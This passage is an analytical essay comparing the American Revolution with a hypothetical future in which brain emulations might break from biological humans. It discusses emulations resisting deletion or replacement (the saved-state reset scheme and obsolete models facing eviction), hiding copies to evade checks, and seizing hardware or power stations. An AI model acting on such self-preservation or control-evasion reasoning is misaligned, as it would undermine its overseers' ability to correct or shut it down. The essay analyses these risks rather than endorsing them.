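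The colonial case suggests that a shared grievance might override all this. If biological humans passed a law that applied to all emulations, such as a ban on copying or a tax on running fast, rival clans would have the same grievance at the same time. They would need a word for everyone the law affected, much as colonial printers did.

### Rebelling as Britons

The historian John Murrin argued that the American colonies became more British in the decades before independence, a process he called Anglicisation. In Massachusetts, his best-known case, the Puritan founders had distrusted lawyers and set up courts unlike those in England. By the 1760s the colony had a trained bar that argued from English precedents, and its senior judges and lawyers wore robes and wigs. Colonies that once had little in common came to resemble one another because each was copying Britain.

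T. H. Breen agrees that the colonists thought of themselves as British. In *Ideology and Nationalism on the Eve of the American Revolution* (1997), he complains that for four decades historians had studied local life in America at the expense of the wider empire. On his account, British nationalism mattered first. National pride grew in Britain in the middle of the eighteenth century, and the colonists expected to share it as equals. They were offended to find that people in Britain regarded them as inferiors.

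The growth of Atlantic shipping and post, and the American demand for Blackstone, fit this view better than they fit slow estrangement. The view also counts against Hartz's claim that a fragment stops changing once it breaks off. Merritt's counts are compatible with it, because thirteen colonies that each grew more English would have found it easier to understand one another, and so to act together under a new name when they needed one.

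If Murrin and Breen are right, the colonists still shared British values when they broke away, and could rebel in the name of those values. Colonists who had learned, as Englishmen did, that no one should take their property without the consent of their representatives judged Parliament by that principle. Someone without that belief might have resented the taxes as an expense, but would not have felt cheated of a right. Growing more like the British could make the quarrel worse, because it led colonists to expect better treatment from Britain.

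The two accounts may be partly compatible, because an offshoot's culture can converge with its parent's in many visible ways and still diverge on the one question that leads to a fight. Colonists could copy English wigs, teacups and legal textbooks while keeping an older English idea of what limited a government's power. By then, most politicians in Britain had come to think Parliament had no legal superior.

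Keeping emulations' values human might not keep them loyal, and checks for cultural drift might give no warning of a quarrel. An official checking for drift in the American colonies in 1760 would have found more English law and more English goods every year, and would probably have reported that the connection with Britain was getting stronger.

### Replacing copies before they change

Drift could still be a danger of its own, and emulations offer a way to stop it that no empire had. Shulman proposes using saved states, complete records of an emulation at one moment. Someone would save an emulation whose motives seem trustworthy and test copies of it exhaustively, with psychological examinations, staged situations and direct inspection of the running software. Fresh copies would then do the work. Each would run for a short time, and a new copy from the same saved state would replace it before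 experience could change its values.

Hanson estimates that emulations would have enough storage to save themselves at least every five subjective minutes. But the copies would have to agree to be deleted, and Shulman admits that anyone mainly concerned for their own survival would rather escape. He would look for people who see deletion differently. Some might think it no worse than waking up after a party with no memory of the night before. Others might accept it as a soldier accepts death for a country, knowing that other copies will carry on.

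Resetting an emulation to a saved copy would preserve the motives, loyalties and skills it had when it was saved, but erase anything it learned afterwards, along with any new friendships and its sense of how the work was going. An emulation that ran 1,000 times faster than a human brain and was replaced after each subjective month would last about 43 minutes of calendar time. If it wrote to a biological human who took an hour to answer, the reply would go to a successor with no memory of the question.

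The group could save a new state whenever a copy had learned something worth keeping, as Shulman suggests for longer jobs. But the new state would include any change in values that came with the learning, so the group would have to repeat its tests each time. Alternatively, each copy could leave written notes for the next. If the notes recorded how biological humans had treated earlier copies, a fresh copy might reach the same angry conclusion as its predecessors, since it would have the same mind and the same evidence. Colonial culture had 169 years to drift between Jamestown and independence, or 62 calendar days at a thousandfold speed-up, but a grievance that follows directly from values already in the saved state wouldn't need that time to form.

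The method would preserve bad values as reliably as good ones. Shulman suggests that copies of one saved state could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, and that they might uphold either a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". The outcome would depend on whoever chose the saved state, who might not be a biological human. He proposes the method mainly for coordinated groups of copies that serve the group's own aims, and such a group could use it to keep its members committed to a break with humanity.

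Resets would not stop selection between lineages either. In the example of the two workers, the hard worker's copies would still take over even if every copy returned to its saved state each evening. Shulman thinks the best course may be to shape the character of early emulations through careful selection, testing and cultivation, so that any group that came to dominate would at least start with values close to ours.

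A lineage of emulations that never changed could still come to differ from us, for the reason Hartz gave about French Canada. Suppose a firm saves an emulation in 2090 and is still making copies from that state in 2130. Biological humans would have had forty years to change their minds about religion, family, government and perhaps the rights of emulations. The copies would still hold the opinions of 2090, and the gap would be wider the more completely resets returned them to the saved state.

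## Growth that shifts the balance between colony and parent

A government can ignore a few thousand colonists with odd opinions, but it has more to worry about if their numbers double every generation, because they may one day be too strong to overrule. In 1751 Benjamin Franklin, a printer and politician in Philadelphia, forecast that the English in America would outnumber those in England within a century, and he thought Britain should be very pleased about it.

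### Franklin's forecast and Burke's figures

Franklin's essay, which the National Humanities Center's *Two Americans on Trade and the Colonies' Value to Great Britain* reprints in full, starts from the idea that people marry when they can afford a family. Farmers already occupied the land in Europe, so many labourers there married late or never. In America a labourer could soon save enough to buy a farm, and could expect his children to do the same. Franklin estimated eight births per marriage in America and four in Europe. If half of the eight grew up and married at about twenty, four adults would replace each couple, and the population would double every twenty years.

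He used a more cautious doubling time of 25 years for his long forecast. He put the English population of North America at just over a million, and four doublings would raise it to 16 million by about 1850.

Franklin was right that America would outgrow England, but partly by luck. The American census of 1850 counted 23.2 million people, of whom 19.6 million were white, and the census of England and Wales a year later counted 17.9 million. Franklin's forecast of 16 million would have fallen short because he had not expected a fully settled country like England to grow much, and its population had roughly tripled. America made up the difference by growing a little faster than he forecast. Many of the extra people were Irish or German immigrants, and many Americans lived on land that had never belonged to the thirteen colonies. Lohr points out in *Benjamin Franklin and Exponential Growth* that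 Franklin's starting figure of one million also left out Native American and Black people. But his growth rate was about right for the years before the colonies broke away. Their population grew from about 250,000 in 1700 to 2.1 million in 1770, doubling every 23 years.

Burke put the American colonies' population first when he asked the Commons to make peace in 1775. He counted at least two million colonists of European descent and half a million other people, and warned that the population was growing so fast that any exaggerated figure would soon be accurate: "Whilst we are discussing any given magnitude, they are grown to it."

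Burke then turned to trade. Exports to the colonies had risen from £569,930 in 1704 to £6,022,132 in 1772, or from about one-twelfth of English exports to more than a third. These totals overstate the importance of the thirteen colonies, because Burke included the West Indies and the African trade that supplied the colonies with enslaved people. He also included Scotland's exports for 1772 but not for 1704, and called the increase twelvefold, though by his own figures it was a little under elevenfold. Still, exports to the mainland were growing much faster than exports to the islands. Exports to Pennsylvania alone rose from £11,459 to £507,909. Franklin, in *Essays of Benjamin Franklin*, compared two earlier periods and found that exports to the northern colonies had grown by £3.9 million from the first to the second, while exports to the sugar islands had grown by only £400,000.

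Great Britain had roughly eight million people in 1775, about three times as many as the rebelling colonies. At Franklin's slower rate, the colonists would have needed another forty years to catch up. They broke away while still far outnumbered, so equal population is a poor guide to when an offshoot can leave.

### Why growth can lead to war

Growth alone doesn't explain a war, since both sides could adjust their bargain as the colony grew. War destroys lives and property, so some peaceful division should leave each side better off than fighting. The political scientist James Fearon showed in 1995 how two sides could know of such a division and still fight. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) restates and extends Fearon's model.

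Suppose a parent and an offshoot are arguing over an income of 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it, and the winner would take the remaining 80. The parent has an 80 percent chance of winning a war today. But the offshoot is growing, and by the next round of bargaining its chance of winning will rise from 20 to 50 percent.

| Course | Parent's yearly income | Offshoot's yearly income |
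|---|---|---|
| War now (on average) | 64 | 16 |
| Peace now and a new bargain once the offshoot has grown | 60 | 40 |
| Peace now, with the offshoot keeping a promise to take only 30 | 70 | 30 |

If the parent waits, the grown offshoot could expect 40 from a war, so the parent must concede 40 to avoid one. That leaves the parent with 60, less than the 64 it could expect from fighting now. Both sides would do better if the offshoot kept a promise to take only 30, but once it had grown it could get 40, and nobody could hold it to the promise. The parent knows this and attacks while it is still strong. This is a commitment problem, in which two sides would both gain from a bargain but can't trust each other to keep it once their relative power changes.

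A parent that cares enough about the future will fight when

increase in the offshoot's chance of winning × share of the income that survives a war > share that war destroys

In the example, 0.3 × 0.8 is 0.24, which is more than 0.2. If war destroyed 30 percent of the income instead, the left side would be 0.21 and the parent would rather make concessions. Neither side has to be mistaken about the other's strength or intentions.

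The speed of the change matters as well as its size. Powell's general condition compares what the two sides save by avoiding war with how far power shifts before they can bargain again. A parent may be able to accommodate a large shift that comes in small steps. At Franklin's slower rate, the colonial population grew by 0.7 percent in the three months that London and Boston needed to exchange letters. Population growth alone was probably too gradual to make war in 1775 better for Britain than another bargain.

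### Whether British ministers reasoned this way

Some people in Britain did worry that the colonies were becoming too strong. As the Seven Years' War drew to an end, several pamphleteers wanted to return Canada to France and keep the sugar island of Guadeloupe instead, partly because colonists with French neighbours would still need British protection. Franklin replied in 1760 that the colonies were too jealous of one another to unite against Britain. The government kept Canada, so ministers either didn't share the fear or feared France more. Keeping Canada removed the colonists' main reason to want a British army nearby, which changed the balance within a few years, much faster than births could. It also fits Powell's condition better than population growth does.

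Foreign observers had forecast a break earlier. Lecky's *A History of England in the Eighteenth Century* reports that the French statesman Argenson expected the colonies to rebel and form a republic. In 1750 Turgot, later France's finance minister, compared colonies to fruit that stays on the stem only until it is ripe. British commentators had come to think that Britain's wealth, and even its independence, depended on America, according to wartime writings quoted by Brewminate. Anyone who believed both that the colonies would break away and that Britain depended on them had a motive to tighten control early.

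It is harder to show that ministers acted on that motive. Tucker and Hendrickson, in *The Fall of the First British Empire*, stress the aftermath of the Seven Years' War and challenge the common view that a well-defined arrangement existed in 1763 and that Britain turned against it because of a new idea of empire. If they are right, ministers may have thought they were defending an authority that was already slipping, which comes close to the reasoning in the model. But the war debt would have made ministers want American money even if the colonies had stopped growing. And a government that meant to strike before it grew weaker would hardly have repealed the Stamp Act and then dropped most of the next duties in 1770, before turning to coercion in 1774.

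Burke expected the colonies to keep growing, so he urged Britain to concede at once. A superior power could offer peace "with honor and with safety", he said, whereas a weak one would seem to be acting from fear. He added that a government could still use force if conciliation failed, but could not hope for reconciliation if force failed. His advice depended on the colonists staying attached to Britain once they were stronger, and the model assumes that nobody can guarantee this. Burke would have replied that affection and habit could keep them attached even if a contract couldn't, but Parliament rejected his proposals and the idea went untested.

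A mother country's promises can be as doubtful as its colony's. In *Why Was the American Revolution a War?*, Lake (2025) finds that both Britain and the colonies had commitment problems, which he traces more to politics within each than to shifting power. He argues that Britain could not credibly promise to limit its own authority. Biological humans who could switch emulations off would have the same difficulty, since emulations would have only our word that we would never do it.

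### When a parent gives up

A parent country that expects to weaken can also leave. Between 1946 and 1976 the European powers granted independence to all their large colonies in Africa and Southeast Asia. *Population Increase and the End of Colonialism* (Grossman and Iyigun, 1997) offers an economic explanation. In its model, indigenous people divide their time between productive work and subversion. Population growth raises what each person can gain from subversion, until the colony becomes a net burden on the country that rules it.

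In the model, people choose to spend time on subversion for private gain. This doesn't require a shared culture or a sense of nationhood, so the model could apply to emulations who cared little about being emulations. It does require that people control their own time. An employer who could watch an emulation's every action, or replace it each evening with a saved copy, would leave it little time for subversion. Because the model describes indigenous people under foreign rule, it is weaker evidence about settlers who governed much of their own affairs.

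A European government that found a colony too expensive could bring its officials home. Biological humans would find it harder to withdraw from an emulation society that shared their planet and perhaps their power grid, because they would still have to live beside it after they stopped governing it.

### How soon emulations could match us in number

If the number of biological humans stays constant, the time to parity depends on two quantities, the ratio between the populations and the time emulations take to double:

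doublings to parity = log₂(biological humans ÷ emulations)

One million emulations and eight billion biological humans give a ratio of 8,000, which takes about 13 doublings to close.

| Emulations at the start | Doublings to eight billion | Time if numbers double monthly | Time if numbers double yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 23 months | 23 years |
| 1 million | 13 | 13 months | 13 years |
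| 100 million | 6.3 | 6 months | 6 years |
| 1 billion | 3 | 3 months | 3 years |

If emulations doubled in number every month, they would still be less than 2 percent as numerous as biological humans six months before the two populations were equal. They would reach the ratio at which the American colonies rebelled only about seven weeks before parity. If a legislature took six months to agree on a policy, there would be 64 times as many emulations when it finished as when it started. Burke's complaint about discussing a population while it grew would be far more serious for emulations than it was for the colonies in 1775. Powell's condition would also matter far more, because power could shift a great deal between one bargain and the next.

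Population counts also understate how much thinking the emulations would do. At a speed-up of 1,000, a million emulations would experience as many hours each day as a billion people. They would match humanity's total if their population doubled three more times.

The monthly rate comes from Hanson, who expects an emulation economy to double every few weeks. Ordinary economies can build machines quickly but have to wait about twenty years for new workers. Once factories could make the hardware that workers run on, labour could grow as fast as other capital. Hanson extrapolates his estimate from how long factories now take to produce their own mass in goods, and from how growth accelerated when people took up farming and later industry. Even if the economy doubled monthly, the number of emulations would keep pace only if hardware for running them kept its share of output.

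Hardware is a serious obstacle at the start. If each emulation needed at least 10,000 top-end chips, a rough estimate from 2026, a million emulations would need at least ten billion. At 700 watts each, ten billion chips would draw about seven terawatts, roughly twice the world's average electricity use. Starting from a population of a million therefore assumes that engineers have already greatly reduced the hardware and power each emulation needs. Parity might follow 13 months later, but that figure doesn't indicate when the first million would exist.

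### Land and children, machines and owners

Franklin's colonists needed land to multiply, and they took it from Native Americans, often by force or fraud. The British government had little control over how much land they took or how many children they had. But an emulation can copy itself only onto spare hardware, so if biological humans own the hardware, they decide how many emulations exist.

A large population can still have little power. In Britain's sugar islands, enslaved Africans outnumbered white colonists for generations, while the planters controlled the land, the weapons and the assemblies. Eight billion emulations running on rented machines might be similarly weak, at least until they owned machines of their own or persuaded the machines' guards to help them.

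But owners might not use their control to limit growth, because each would collect rent from additional emulations while everyone would share the risk from a larger population. Hanson thinks strong global coordination could restrain copying, but only with strong surveillance that would be hard to manage. Owners might also give away control in a single deal. Powell shows that a concession can lead to war if it suddenly makes the other side much stronger, as when a state surrenders a mountain pass. Gaining control of a chip factory or a power station could strengthen emulations in the same way.

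Chadefaux's *Bargaining over power* (2011) asks why a rising state doesn't reassure its rival by limiting its own future strength, as states sometimes do when they abandon weapons programmes. Emulations could offer to cap their numbers or their hardware, but the offer would reassure biological humans only if they could check it, and a copy is easier to hide than an army. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance) describes Debs and Monteiro's argument that the classic commitment problem can't explain preventive war without uncertainty about what the other side is doing. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 over a nuclear programme that didn't exist. Biological humans might likewise attack because they wrongly suspected emulations of making secret copies.

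If biological humans capped emulations' hardware, they would face a different risk: the emulations might start a war while they were still the weaker side. In Fearon's model the declining side wants to fight early and the rising side would rather wait. Franklin's arithmetic gave the colonists a reason to wait too, yet they fought in 1775, when they were still weaker than Britain. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) suggests one reason a rising state might do this: a stronger state may be holding back its economic growth, and victory would let it invest freely. In 1763 Britain had forbidden settlement west of the Appalachians, where many colonists hoped to farm. A cap on hardware would be a much greater loss for emulations who could otherwise multiply a thousandfold in ten months.

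## Conflicting economic interests

Britain had regulated the colonists' trade for more than a century before it tried to keep them out of the West. Parliament began passing the Navigation Acts in 1651 to take Atlantic shipping from the Dutch and keep the profits inside the empire. Only ships owned and mostly crewed by British subjects could carry goods to and from the colonies. Colonists counted as British subjects, so the Acts protected shipowners in Boston as well as London from Dutch competition.

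Other clauses controlled where goods could go. Colonists had to send certain products, called enumerated goods, to Britain even when the final customer was in Amsterdam. Tobacco was the most valuable of these. The others included indigo (a blue dye), furs, naval stores such as tar and pitch, and rice, though after 1730 planters could ship rice directly to southern Europe. The colonists also had to buy their European and Asian goods through Britain.

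A Virginia planter's tobacco bound for Holland had to stop first at a British port, where it incurred port fees, merchants' commissions and any import duty the Treasury did not refund. British middlemen and the Treasury gained, and the planter received a lower price. In return, Parliament banned tobacco farming in Britain, taxed rival foreign goods more heavily, and paid subsidies (bounties) on indigo and naval stores.

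### What the Acts cost

Historians had long disagreed about whether the colonists lost much by this. In *A Quantitative Approach to the Study of the Effects of British Imperial Policy*, the economist Thomas (1965) tried to calculate the loss. He compared the colonies with an independent America that still had to trade with protectionist empires, since nobody was offering free trade. His comparison starts in 1763 because he thought colonists who left the British Empire earlier would have ended up in the French or Spanish one.

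Thomas estimated what tobacco planters would have received before the Revolution if they could have shipped direct. He divided the Amsterdam price before the Revolution by the ratio of Amsterdam to Philadelphia prices afterward, when Americans could ship direct. For 1770, his estimate was 49 percent higher than the price planters received. He added a smaller sum for the extra tobacco they would have grown at the higher price. The same method gave a rice price 105 percent higher, but he had only one pre-war observation for rice.

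| Thomas's estimate for 1770 | Cost to the colonies |
|---|---|
| Lower earnings from tobacco | £326,000 |
| Lower earnings from rice | £120,000 |
| Lower earnings from other enumerated goods | £53,000 |
| Gain from bounties and favourable duties | −£88,000 |
| Dearer imports | £121,000 |
| Gain from British military and naval protection | −£351,000 |
| Net cost | £181,000 |

The net cost was 42 cents per colonist, when the average income was perhaps $100 a year. Thomas deliberately chose assumptions that made the burden look heavy. He also noted that the United States later spent about £487,000 a year on defence and diplomacy. If British protection was worth that much in 1770, the net cost falls to about 10 cents.

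McCloskey (2025), in *Economic Causes and Consequences of the American Revolution*, points out that foreign trade was a modest part of the colonial economy because colonists got their bread, meat, houses and most of their furniture from one another or made them at home. Thomas's figures support this, with total exports in 1770 of only about $7 per person.

Larry Sawers challenged this conclusion in 1992. His main objections appear in lecture slides by Parman (2018), *The Colonial Economy*. Sawers thought Thomas had measured the wrong years, because people deciding whether to rebel would think about the long run. As the colonies grew, manufacturing would matter more to them and protection from the French would matter less, so the empire would cost them more and benefit them less. Sawers therefore wanted to compare independence with staying in the empire after 1776. This is a better account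 of how a rebel might think, but it is harder to measure. Thomas could take his prices from America after independence, but the costs of staying can't be observed because the colonies left.

Sawers also objected to averaging the burden over every colonist. Thomas had already acknowledged in *British Imperial Policy and the Economic Interpretation of the American Revolution* (1968) that the Acts fell most heavily on southern planters. In his earlier figures, tobacco and rice accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the burden on exports. If one colonist in a hundred had borne the whole net cost, each would have lost $42 a year. Thomas thought people with such losses could form a "passionate minority" that led the opposition while most farmers hardly noticed the Acts.

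He proposed that historians sample each group affected by Parliament's laws and check whether the losers became rebels and the gainers became loyalists. Less systematic evidence suggests this pattern. The economic historian Richard Grossman, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How bad were the Navigation Acts really?* (2013), says the regions and trades that suffered most tended to support the Revolution most strongly. But according to figures that Parman reproduces, lawyers, whose fees the Acts did not lower, outnumbered merchants among New England's revolutionary leaders and outnumbered planters among the South's.

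### Land, debts and tea

Other British policies hurt small groups of influential people. The ban on settlement beyond the Appalachians and the Quebec Act of 1774, which attached the land north of the Ohio River to Quebec, threatened speculators who hoped to buy western land cheaply and sell it to farmers. George Washington and other leading Virginians had shares in land companies, though most colonists did not.

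Virginia's tobacco planters also bought British goods on credit, against crops they had not yet grown. Many were in debt to British merchants for most of their lives, and Jefferson later complained that the debts passed from father to son. After a banking crisis in 1772, creditors pressed for repayment. Historians disagree about how far debt pushed planters towards rebellion. The peace treaty of 1783 promised that creditors could recover what they were owed, but British merchants had great difficulty collecting through Virginia's courts for years afterwards.

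In 1773 Parliament allowed the East India Company to ship tea straight to America and sell it through agents of its own choosing, which lowered the price even with the tax that Parliament kept on it. Merchants who imported tea through the old channels, or smuggled it from Holland, stood to lose their business to this monopoly. Protesters threw the company's tea into Boston harbour later that year. So a law that would have left the average colonist slightly better off helped start the crisis that ended in war, though the tax also raised a question of principle.

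### Who would trade with a rebel

A colony that expects to be richer outside the empire still has to survive leaving it. Bonfatti (2017), in *The sustainability of empire in a global perspective*, models how this depends on other countries. The model has a mother country with a colony and a foreign power with a colony of its own. Both colonies sell raw materials and buy manufactures. A colony that rebels has to pay for the fighting and loses its trade with the mother country, but it gains self-rule and stops making payments to the mother country. It stays in the empire if

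cost of fighting ≥ value of self-rule + payments escaped − trade lost by leaving

How much trade a colony loses by breaking away depends on whether the foreign empire needs its raw materials. An empire with plenty of its own shuts the colony out to protect its producers, but one that is short of them welcomes a new supplier, so the colony loses less by leaving.

Bonfatti argues that France changed from a competitor to a customer in 1763. Until then France had barred its Caribbean sugar islands from importing food from the British colonies, partly because it wanted Canada to supply them. After losing Canada, France had much less reason to keep the ban and began to relax it in the mid-1760s. New England sold 63 percent of its exports in the West Indies and only 18 percent in the British Isles, so its merchants could hope that French customers would replace the British ones they would lose if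 they left the empire. Britain was also enforcing its own restrictions on trade with the foreign islands more strictly. New England therefore had more to gain by leaving just as the French military threat disappeared.

Virginia and Maryland also had foreign customers waiting, since continental Europe consumed most of their tobacco and the French government earned a good deal of revenue from it. South Carolina and Georgia were in a weaker position, because their indigo sold only in Britain, where it received a bounty, and the French and Spanish empires produced better indigo themselves. At the First Continental Congress in 1774, South Carolina's delegates fought to exempt rice and indigo from a boycott of exports to Britain, and Georgia sent no delegates. They had reason to be cautious. American indigo exports fell from 488,000 pounds in 1790 to about 5,000 in 1800, while most of New England's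 main exports were well above their pre-war level by the early 1790s.

South Carolina's reluctance is hard to reconcile with Thomas's estimates, in which rice planters lost a larger share of their price than anyone else. If the burden of the Acts had decided who rebelled, the planters should have been among the keenest to do so. Thomas may have erred by relying on a single rice price, or the planters may have worried more about losing their existing market than about missing a better one.

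Bonfatti's explanation also has exceptions. Pennsylvania sold a lot of food in the West Indies but was slow to support independence. Trade with the French islands was mostly smuggling under British law, so there are almost no records of how much it grew after 1763.

### Who would pay whom in an emulation economy

Hanson expects emulations' wages to fall to no more than about four times the cost of their hardware and utilities once firms have scanned 1,000 people who compete for jobs and found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. Biological humans could not live on such wages. Most would lose their jobs and, if lucky, live on the returns from property such as land, shares and computing hardware, much as retirees do now.

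Suppose a firm pays an emulation 100 a month. Hanson thinks emulations would spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling, so suppose it spends 40 on each and has 20 left for everything else. Most of the 80 pays for making new hardware and running power stations, work that other emulations mostly do. The rest is the owners' return on their capital. If that return is a quarter of the 80, the owners receive 20, as much as the emulation has left for itself. An emulation that worked twelve hours a day might well question why the owners should receive that much.

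That would depend on what the owners did with their 20. In an economy that doubled every month, they could reinvest nearly all of it and still live well. Suppose biological humans began by spending half of total output and kept spending the same amount while the economy doubled ten times. Their spending would fall to about 0.05 percent of output, a much lighter burden than even the 0.4 percent of income that Thomas estimated for the Navigation Acts. But because they had reinvested the rest of their income, they would still own a large share of the economy. Emulations would therefore gain far more by taking that property than by refusing to support biological humans.

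Most emulations might not share in that gain for long. If a revolt abolished the owners' return, hardware would become cheaper to rent and firms would make more copies, until competition pushed wages down to the new, lower cost of running an emulation. There would be more emulations, each about as poor as before. The lasting gains would go to whoever controlled the hardware afterwards, probably a few rich clans and the fast emulations who worked as managers, the equivalent of Thomas's passionate minority.

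Some of those clans would have reason to hesitate. Hanson expects clans to pool their money and invest in firms, and a clan with large investments would depend on the same property laws as a biological shareholder. If emulations seized biological humans' property, the clan might worry that its own could be next. Owners of emulations would have less at stake than slaveholders did, because Hanson thinks that wages so close to costs would leave little profit in owning a worker. Ownership of the machines would be a more serious source of conflict than ownership of the emulations.

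Bonfatti's model suggests that emulations who worked mainly for other emulations would lose the least by leaving, since they could do without biological customers. Those who worked as carers or entertainers for biological humans would depend on them as South Carolina's indigo planters depended on Britain. A country that offered rebel emulations chips and electricity would play the part of France. Governments could make leaving less attractive by agreeing never to supply rebels, but each would be tempted to break the agreement to gain an enormously productive workforce.

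### Emulations facing replacement

The Navigation Acts cost some planters part of their income, but an emulation that could not pay for its hardware might stop existing. *"Evicting" brain emulations* (MinibearRex, 2012) summarises a November 2008 blog post in which Shulman discussed this danger. Even slightly better new models of emulation can outcompete the old ones, whose landlords can then evict them. The old models would probably resent this. If they were also smarter, faster and better unified than biological humans, they could be very dangerous.

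Low wages make the threat of obsolescence severe. Suppose an emulation earns 100 for work that costs it 90 in hardware and power, and a new model with the same costs does 15 percent more work in the same time. Competition pushes the pay for the old model's output down to 87, which no longer covers its costs. Its copies all do the job equally well, so they become obsolete together. A million copies that already trust one another could learn at the same moment that they are about to lose everything. They might then organise faster than Virginia's planters, who took years and had much less at stake.

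Shulman's post and Hanson's reply, "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap", were part of a longer debate later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Hanson argued that hunters would have found farming life repugnant, and that farmers would have felt the same about industrial life, yet the groups that adopted the new way of life did so well that others copied them or gave way to them. People used to cheap copies might likewise come to accept that copies end.

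This works better for a copy that ends after an afternoon's work than for a model that has become obsolete, because the copy can take comfort in the others that will carry on, while a better model replaces the whole lineage. Selection might make the problem worse. Shulman later argued that competition would favour groups of emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such members might accept their own deletion if it helped their lineage, but they might also fight to save the lineage from being replaced.

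Hanson's more practical answer is cheap retirement. An emulation that had worked at 1,000 times human speed could retire at ordinary human speed for about a thousandth of the cost. A landlord who offered this to every evicted tenant would spend very little to avoid a revolt. But the retirees would have to trust someone to keep paying for them long after they had stopped being useful or dangerous, which is another commitment problem. Hanson also warns that a slow retiree could expect to live only as long as the civilisation around it stayed stable.

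Evicted emulations would not necessarily turn against biological humans. If a rich clan of emulations owned the hardware, the evicted would have a quarrel with that clan, and biological humans might only be bystanders. The danger to biological humans would be greatest if they owned the hardware themselves.

### Heavy losses without a break

The colonists lived under the Navigation Acts for more than a century without rebelling, and broke away when their average net cost was probably below one percent of income. The Spanish colonies in America bore heavier burdens for longer. Spain made their trade pass through Spanish ports and taxed it there, took a share of their silver, and kept most of the best government posts for men from Spain. A large rebellion in Peru in 1780 failed, and the wars that ended Spanish rule on the mainland began only after Napoleon invaded Spain in 1808.

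Bonfatti thinks foreign customers mattered there too. British industry needed raw materials and wanted markets, so the colonists could expect to trade with Britain if they left the Spanish empire. British merchants lent more than £1 million to Simón Bolívar, who led the wars in the north of the continent. The colonists had long had reasons to complain about Spain, and by 1810 Spain was also weaker and they had a rich trading partner in Britain.

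Enslaved people lost the most under British rule in America. They lost their freedom and all their wages, which was far more than Thomas's 42 cents. Many resisted, but they seldom had the weapons, money or foreign allies to win. Planters and merchants, who had lost far less, broke up the empire.

Low wages would be a poor predictor of revolt among emulations. As Hanson notes, most people before industrialisation also lived near subsistence, and they rarely overthrew their landlords. Biological humans would have more to fear from a few fast, wealthy emulation clans whose investments a new law had just made worthless, especially if a foreign government was offering them computer chips.

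## Self-government before the break

To break up an empire, a few rich colonists with grievances had to agree on a plan and get other people to follow it. Every colony that rebelled already had an elected assembly, which gave them the means to do both. Most white men with property could vote for its members, who were usually wealthy planters, merchants or lawyers.

### How the assemblies gained control

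The assemblies' power came mostly from control over taxes and spending. Virginia's assembly claimed the right to tax in 1624, according to *The Rise of the Assembly*, and the Crown then allowed assemblies the same right in every later royal colony. Assemblies also copied the House of Commons, which had won control over spending. *Emergence of Colonial Government* adds that they could propose laws themselves instead of only responding to the governor's proposals.

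A royal governor took his orders from the king but usually relied on the assembly for his salary. In the 1720s the Massachusetts assembly repeatedly ignored royal instructions to give the governor a permanent salary, and Macmillan's *The Rise of Colonial Assemblies* reports that North Carolina, New Jersey and Pennsylvania did the same. A governor who needed a new vote for his pay had a strong reason to sign the assembly's bills. *Foreign Rule Breaks Down* mentions some governors who refused to cooperate and received nothing, or one penny.

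Control of money also gave the assemblies a say in defence. *Colonial Assemblies* explains that Quakers led Pennsylvania's assembly, and their pacifism delayed the militia that western settlers wanted. Some assemblies also appointed local officials, audited the accounts and decided which districts could elect members.

British ministers let this happen because the colonies were profitable and they had more urgent business. *Posture of Hostility* (Greene 1977) quotes an official who advised in 1722 that government should be "as Easy and mild as possible" to attract settlers. The Board of Trade followed colonial affairs but, according to Dinsmore Documentation, had almost no power to make final decisions. In 1745 the Board reprimanded the governor of North Carolina for not having written in more than three years. Meanwhile, politicians in London took over the right to fill colonial posts and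 used it to reward their own supporters, which left governors with few jobs to offer in return for votes.

Greene thinks this arrangement worked because nobody defined it. Colonial leaders ran their own internal affairs, while people in Britain still believed London was supreme. The assemblies were not plotting independence. *The British Atlantic Empire before the American Revolution* (Marshall and Williams, 1980) stresses that leading colonists were generally more inclined to cooperate with British interests than to oppose them.

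### Why stricter rule came too late

Greene dates the end of salutary neglect to 1748, when the Earl of Halifax took charge of the Board of Trade, rather than to the usual 1763. The Board met 78 times in 1747 and 140 times in 1750. It ordered governors to follow their instructions strictly and tried to win back powers from the assemblies. The assemblies refused to give them up, and by 1756 Britain had hardly more control over the older colonies than in 1748. Officials concluded that only Parliament could make the colonists obey. On this account, the measures that followed the Seven Years' War were Britain's second attempt to tighten control.

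The Board conceded that some assemblies had long used the powers it wanted to remove, but it held that these powers had never been legitimate. The colonists thought long use made them legitimate. England had no written constitution, and Englishmen defended many of their own rights by showing how old they were. Whenever a governor gave way, he set a precedent that supported the assembly. By 1765, a rule that would have taken nothing from the first settlers could take away a power that their great-grandchildren had grown up with.

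Britain controlled Georgia and Nova Scotia closely from the start. The Board of Trade insisted that both have elected assemblies, against the governor's wishes in Nova Scotia, but stopped them from acquiring the habits of the older assemblies. Nova Scotia never joined the rebellion, and Georgia joined late. This fits the idea that people resent losing self-rule more than never having had it. But both colonies were also small, exposed to attack and dependent on money from Parliament, and Georgia did eventually rebel.

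Parliament's defenders replied that Parliament had not given up a power by failing to use it. They compared the colonial assemblies to town corporations, which could make local rules but could not overrule an act of Parliament. They also argued that every state needed one final authority. Thomas Hutchinson, the governor of Massachusetts, told his assembly in January 1773 that he knew of no line between Parliament's supremacy and the total independence of the colonies. The assembly answered that if there was no such line, the colonists must be either Parliament's vassals or independent, and that they had surely never meant to be vassals.

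Greene explains why British politicians could not simply compromise. They valued Parliament's supremacy as the greatest achievement of the revolution of 1688, which had ended the threat of arbitrary kings. Few of them could take seriously an empire with one king and several equal parliaments. Their legal case was respectable, but it gave them no way to govern people who rejected it. Burke told the Commons in 1775 that "Obedience is what makes government", not the name it goes by.

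### From assemblies to a Congress

The Board's earlier campaign had provoked quarrels in one colony at a time, so the colonists had little reason to resist together. The Stamp Act affected them all, and in October 1765 delegates from nine colonies met in New York and compared their experiences. Christopher Gadsden of South Carolina came home convinced that the separate attacks on different assemblies had "the appearance of design".

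Merchants in the main ports also agreed to stop importing British goods, and British exporters who were losing sales petitioned Parliament to repeal the act. A second boycott, against the duties Parliament imposed in 1767, collapsed in 1770 when New York's merchants started importing again. Each merchant could profit by importing while his rivals abstained, and the organisers had trouble preventing this.

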